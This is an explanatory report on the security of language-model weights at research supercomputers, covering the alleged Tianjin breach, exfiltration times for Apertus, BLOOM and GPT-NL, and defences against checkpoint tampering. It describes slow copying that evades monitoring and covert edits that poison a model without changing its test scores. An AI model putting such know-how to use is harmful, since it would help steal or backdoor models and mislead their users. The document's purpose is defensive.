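Destroying a key makes encrypted copies useless, but it doesn't help if a thief has already decrypted the weights and copied them to a computer outside the centre. The chance of such a theft depends partly on how fast someone can copy a checkpoint out and whether anyone would notice. The harm depends on what the team had planned to do with the model.

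### The alleged theft from Tianjin

In February 2026, an account called FlamingChina posted files on Telegram and claimed to have taken more than 10 petabytes from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a state-run centre with more than 6,000 clients. *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* (Yee, CNN, 7 April) reports that the sellers wanted thousands of dollars for a limited preview and hundreds of thousands for everything. The samples appeared to include documents marked "secret" in Chinese and renderings of bombs and missiles. CNN could not verify where the files came from.

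Outside experts who looked at the samples thought they were real. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told CNN that they were what he would expect from such a centre, because they came from so many kinds of customer. The security researcher Marc Hofer also judged them genuine in *China's massive data leak of military secrets*, a post on his blog NetAskari, but doubted that anyone could have taken 10 petabytes without inside help. The samples came to a few gigabytes, less than a millionth of the claimed total. CNN also consulted Hofer, so there are fewer independent assessments than articles.

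The total, the six months the copying supposedly took and the account of how the hacker got in all come from the seller. In a Telegram conversation, someone claiming to be the hacker told Hofer that the intrusion began with the centre's VPN, which users connect through from outside. A botnet, a network of machines under the hacker's control, then supposedly copied the data out piece by piece and stored it. NetAskari's *NSCC hack* describes a screenshot of this storage holding about the claimed amount, but this is weak evidence because a seller has a clear motive to produce one. After that Hofer leaned towards believing the story, but still advised scepticism.

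Others were more doubtful. PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026) quotes a malware archivist known as Vx-underground, who had never heard of FlamingChina and estimated that storing 10 petabytes would cost at least $43,000 a month. The asking price also varied strangely. *Tianjin supercomputer breach*, on the aviation website Fliegerfaust, cites a security company's finding that the first listing asked for only about $320. The same article points out that screenshots of a system's directories can show that somebody got in, but not how much data they took.

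*Alleged 10 Petabyte Data Theft From China’s Tianjin Supercomputing Hub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the Chinese authorities had not confirmed the breach as of 10 April, and they do not seem to have confirmed or denied it since. None of these accounts mentions model weights among the files, but the centre advertises support for PyTorch, so its disks may well have held some.

The samples make it likely that somebody took data from the centre. The figure of 10 petabytes is much less certain, but even a small fraction of that would be plenty for a thief who wanted model weights.

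### How long a copy would take

If the seller's figures are right, the average speed was

$$\frac{10^{16}\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{182.5\ \text{days} \times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds per day}} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits per second},$$

or about 5 Gbit/s. BLOOM's weights, at 352 GB, would leave in a little over nine minutes. For comparison, Coles and colleagues give CSCS's external bandwidth as 400 Gbit/s.

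| Speed | Apertus 70B, weights only (140 GB) | BLOOM, weights only (352 GB) | Apertus 70B, full checkpoint (about 1.26 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s, an ordinary home connection | 3 hours | 8 hours | 28 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 19 minutes | 47 minutes | 3 hours |
| 5.1 Gbit/s, the alleged Tianjin average | 4 minutes | 9 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 400 Gbit/s, all of CSCS's external bandwidth | 3 seconds | 7 seconds | 25 seconds |

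The last row is a theoretical limit, because a thief would need to read the files that fast, have the whole connection to themselves and own a receiving system that could keep up. The first row is more useful because it shows that someone with an ordinary connection could copy Apertus in an evening.

The doubts about Tianjin mostly concern the amount of data, and they don't apply to model weights, which are much smaller. Ten petabytes is about 28,000 copies of BLOOM, and storing one copy would cost about $1.50 a month at Vx-underground's lower price. Hofer thought somebody would eventually notice a constant transfer of ten petabytes. That is reasonable for a transfer lasting six months, but much less so for one lasting nine minutes, which is about how long one copy of BLOOM would take at the same rate. Even a thousandth of what FlamingChina claimed to have taken would equal 28 copies of BLOOM.

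A patient thief could also go slowly. Spreading the 140 GB of Apertus over 30 days would take

$$\frac{140 \times 10^{9} \times 8}{30 \times 86{,}400} \approx 430{,}000\ \text{bits per second},$$

less than most video calls use.

### Why the transfer might look normal

Moving large files is part of a research centre's normal work. Climate and physics groups routinely send results to their home institutions, and the training text for Apertus came to 63 TB, 450 times the size of the finished model's weights. Anna might copy a checkpoint to her university several times a month to test it there. If a thief stole her password and copied one out, the account and the amount of data would look normal, and only the destination might look unusual.

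Fliegerfaust argues that a shared supercomputer hides steady transfers better than an ordinary company network does, because so much research data is always moving. Cary made a related point to CNN about Tianjin. He said defenders are less likely to notice an intruder who sends a little data to each of many servers than one who sends everything to one place, though he didn't consider the method especially clever.

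The web crawling that alarmed internet providers during the Apertus project reached a very large number of sites, but copying the model to one rented server would not have bothered anyone outside the centre. The crawling also shows that users could reach many outside addresses from within CSCS, which makes it harder for a centre to notice an unfamiliar one.

A centre that wanted to catch a theft of weights could look for several things:

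- an account that suddenly sends far more than it usually does;
- a destination that nobody in the project has used before;
- a large transfer that starts soon after the same account has opened a checkpoint.

The third is the most specific, but it needs records of which files each account opened and how much data each account sent out, and a centre may keep these separately or not at all. Encryption doesn't hide the amount of data or its destination, so a centre can watch for all three without reading anyone's traffic. The thresholds have to be low, because an alarm set at 1 TB a day would miss a copy of Apertus even if someone made it in a single morning.

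Limiting transfers may work better than watching them. A centre could block compute nodes from the internet, send all outgoing data through a few transfer nodes, and cap how much each account can send per day. At 20 GB a day, copying Apertus would take a week and BLOOM 18 days, which gives staff time to notice. But an intruder with ten stolen accounts would need only a tenth of that time. Most projects would also find such a limit intolerable, so it would have to apply only to those with data to keep secret, which is awkward at a centre that doesn't ask projects whether they have any.

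None of this stops someone from using the model where it is. If Clara can read the checkpoint, she can load it in one of her own jobs and run it on the centre's GPUs. The weights never leave the centre, and the network records show only the text she sends home.

### What a thief gains from a published model

Someone who steals a model like Apertus or BLOOM shortly before its release gains little except earlier access. The same is true of the intermediate checkpoints that the Apertus team offers for download.

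Someone who steals a checkpoint normally saves the cost of training it. The largest Apertus run used 6 million GPU hours, which would cost about $15 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU hour, but once the weights are public, anyone can save that money without stealing them.

Some public projects, however, never promise to publish.

### GPT-NL, a public model under licence

GPT-NL is a Dutch and English language model that the research organisation TNO is building with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities. The government has put €13.5 million into it. The team trained it on Snellius, the national supercomputer, which SURF runs for researchers in every field. The project publishes its source code, but TNO's *GPT-NL* explains that the weights come under a "controlled licence", so that TNO knows who uses the model and can tell them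 about changes.

Access to GPT-NL has widened slowly. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reported that five organisations had been trying a beta version since late February, and that TNO planned a commercial launch in the second half of the year. According to NL Times' *Artificial Intelligence*, only organisations, not private users, will be able to get the model. IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* mentions plans for a broader public release and then a hosted version, though a public release under a controlled licence is very different from a download open to anyone.

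The news publishers are one reason for the control. GPT-NL (2026), a set of slides from the project, says that the publishers' trade association is supplying 25 years of news from all the newspapers. The publishers expect payment when the model comes out, and Silicon Canals' *Dutch news publishers, TNO to build GPT-NL* reports strict agreements to prevent anyone from extracting their articles from the model.

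A thief wouldn't be bound by any of these agreements. Language models can sometimes repeat passages of their training text, and they do so more often when a passage appeared several times in training. GPT-NL's training made three passes over its data. When TNO serves the model itself, it can log what people ask and block suspicious requests, but someone with the weights can try to extract training text as often as they like without TNO knowing.

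The licence also has to allow for publishers withdrawing their articles, in which case TNO can tell licensed users to switch to a new version. A thief's copy would still contain whatever the model had learned from those articles. A theft of GPT-NL would therefore matter for as long as TNO had commitments to keep, whereas a theft of Apertus would have stopped mattering on the day of its release.

As a piece of technology, GPT-NL is less tempting. The slides list 88 GPUs and three passes of about a month and a half each, which comes to

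$$88 \times 3 \times 1.5 \times 730 \approx 290{,}000\ \text{GPU hours},$$

counting 730 hours to a month. At the same assumed price as for Apertus, that is about $720,000. In the team's own tests of how well models find and use information in long texts, de Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *System Architecture Document*, give GPT-NL an average of 0.80 on texts of 4,096 tokens, against 0.95 for Llama 3.1, a model that Meta had already published. At 16,384 tokens the scores were 0.70 and 0.92. (The team ran these tests on weights from the second of the three passes, so the final model may do better.) A foreign intelligence service that just wanted a capable model could download one for free.

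RAND's security levels are meant to keep capable models from attackers who want the capability. They fit GPT-NL rather badly, because the publishers have the most to lose, and the most likely thief may be someone who wants free use of the model or the articles in it.

### How GPT-NL's checkpoints were stored

The arrangement on Snellius looks much like that on Alps. According to de Oliveira Filho and colleagues, the run saved a checkpoint every 220 steps so that it could restart even if the number of available nodes changed. The team kept its logs and checkpoints in a shared project space, where each training job created a folder whose name included the model's name and size. NIST warns in its guide that this kind of information can identify a model.

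Most of the training ran on nodes that the project had reserved for itself, up to 22 at a time. This helps against an intruder with root on another group's node, because the weights were never in that node's memory. Reserving nodes doesn't change who can open the files on the shared filesystem.

The document describes the folders and file formats but leaves cybersecurity to a separate team, whose job includes securing the model's development. That team may well have restricted access to the project space further, so, as with Apertus, the storage layout alone doesn't show who could open the files.

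SURF runs the machine and is also a partner in the project, so the administrators who could read the checkpoints work for one of the organisations that made them. This makes their access a simpler problem than at most centres, where administrators would be outsiders to the project.

After training, the team converted checkpoints to a compact format with 2 bytes per weight, for use with other software. The model has 26 billion weights, so each converted checkpoint is 52 GB and would take about seven minutes to copy at 1 Gbit/s. It would fit in the memory of one of the newer Snellius GPUs, which have 94 GiB each. Anyone who could read the file and had a small allocation on Snellius could therefore have run the model there.

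The team also built a web application for demonstrations. Staff choose a checkpoint, a job on Snellius loads it, and people on TNO's network can then chat with it. They can try an unreleased model without permission to read its files. But the application offers several versions, including ones the team may later abandon, so it also matters who can use it.

### Versions that nobody meant to release

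A training run leaves behind models that differ from the final one in ways a thief might value. The GPT-NL team treated its intermediate checkpoints as working models, although the draft NIST overlay described intermediate results as having little value. The team ran its long-text tests on weights from the second pass, and its fine-tuning process could start from several base checkpoints, with several variants of each.

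Checkpoints saved before safety training are the obvious worry. This training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and it usually comes late in development. If a team offers its model only through a website, a stolen early checkpoint could answer questions that the public version refuses.

If the team publishes the weights, the early version is worth much less, because anyone can train a downloaded model further and may be able to remove the refusals. This may take little compute. GPT-NL's fine-tuning used 32 GPUs for about 12 hours, or 384 GPU hours, roughly 0.1% of what its main training took. That was ordinary instruction training, not an attempt to remove safeguards, so it is only a rough guide to the compute needed.

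GPT-NL had little safety training. De Oliveira Filho and colleagues write that they left safety objectives out of the first round of fine-tuning because they had no data for them and because other methods might suit those objectives better. TNO also tries to exclude harmful content from the training text, so GPT-NL's early checkpoints should be no more dangerous than later ones from the same period.

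For a model like this, the more sensitive old checkpoints may be those trained on data that was later withdrawn. If a newspaper withdraws from GPT-NL and TNO trains a replacement model, the old checkpoints may still be in the project space or an archive, and TNO now has a reason to delete them that didn't exist when it saved them. A team that makes promises about data needs to know where every old version is, even if it isn't worried about spies.

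### Changing a checkpoint instead of copying it

Because open projects publish their weights, they have less reason than others to care who can read their checkpoints. Tampering is a greater concern for them, since one altered file can reach everyone who downloads the model.

Where a project's umask gives its group write access, any member can overwrite a checkpoint, and so can an intruder who has taken over a member's account. Random damage is usually noticed because the model gets worse. A careful change might go unnoticed if it makes the model give bad answers to one kind of question without changing its scores on standard tests.

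During training, a checkpoint may go uninspected between the job that writes it and the job that reads it. In a chain of jobs like the one used to train Apertus, the next job loads the newest checkpoint automatically. An altered checkpoint would then affect everything trained from it, although further training might gradually erase the change.

Making a file read-only doesn't necessarily stop someone from replacing it. If Anna removes write permission from `weights.pt` but leaves its directory writable by the group, Ben can't edit the file, but he can delete it and put another there under the same name. To prevent this, Anna can remove the group's write access to the directory or set its sticky bit, which lets only a file's owner, the directory's owner and root delete or rename that file.

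### Files that run code when they load

An attacker can also use some checkpoint formats to run code. PyTorch's traditional format relies on pickle, Python's general method for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and someone who alters the file can make it run other code with the permissions of whoever loads it. If Ben, or an intruder using his account, altered a checkpoint and Anna loaded it, the code could read all of Anna's files, including those Ben had no permission to open. In a large training job, it might run on hundreds of nodes at once.

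By default, recent versions of PyTorch accept only numbers and a short list of simple objects from a checkpoint file, and refuse anything else unless the programmer overrides the check. Older versions accept everything, as does a script in which someone has turned off the check to get past an error.

The other answer is a format with nothing to run. A safetensors file begins with a list of the model's parts, with the shape and position of each, and the rest is numbers. The GPT-NL team saves its checkpoints in PyTorch's formats during training and converts them to safetensors afterwards, which protects the people who use the converted files. The conversion program still has to load the originals, so the team has to trust those or use the restricted way of loading them. (Some models also come with program files of their own, and a safe format for the weights doesn't make those safe.)

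Safetensors protects the computer and not the model. Someone can still change the numbers, and the file will load without complaint.

### Checksums and signatures

A team can use checksums to detect changed numbers in a checkpoint. A program reads the whole file and calculates a short value from it, which is 64 characters long with the common SHA-256 method. Changing even one bit of the file gives a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same value. Each job could record the checksum of the file it wrote, and the next job could recalculate it before loading the file and stop if the two differed.

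Calculating a checkpoint's checksums needn't take long, because each process can check its own part. BLOOM's checkpoint was written by 384 processes, each handling about 6 GB. At an assumed speed of 1 GB per second per process, all of them would finish in about six seconds.

The list of checksums has to be stored somewhere the attacker can't write, because anyone who can replace a checkpoint could also replace a list stored next to it. Since the list is tiny, a job can send it to a computer at the university. The list should also record the training step for each checksum. Otherwise somebody could put back a genuine but older checkpoint, and it would pass the check.

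With a digital signature, the team doesn't need to protect the list in the same way. It signs the checksums with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the checksums haven't changed since. This is particularly useful for a published model, because people who download it from another website can still check that they have the file the team signed.

As with encryption, a job that signs every checkpoint during a run needs the private key, so an intruder with root on one of its nodes can sign an altered checkpoint too. A team can sign the finished model on a separate computer and keep the key there.

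A signature also can't show that the weights were sound when the team signed them. If somebody altered the model before then, the team will sign the altered version, and users will trust it more because of the signature. To guard against this, the team needs an unbroken series of checksums from the job that wrote the last checkpoint, through conversion and testing, to the file it signs. Conversion changes the file, so the team has to record the checksums of the original and converted files together.

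When a check fails, the team needs a good copy to restore. Backups and snapshots can provide one, because an intruder logged in as Anna can change the live checkpoint but not last night's snapshot or the copy on tape. For the same reason, they are a nuisance when a team wants to delete something.
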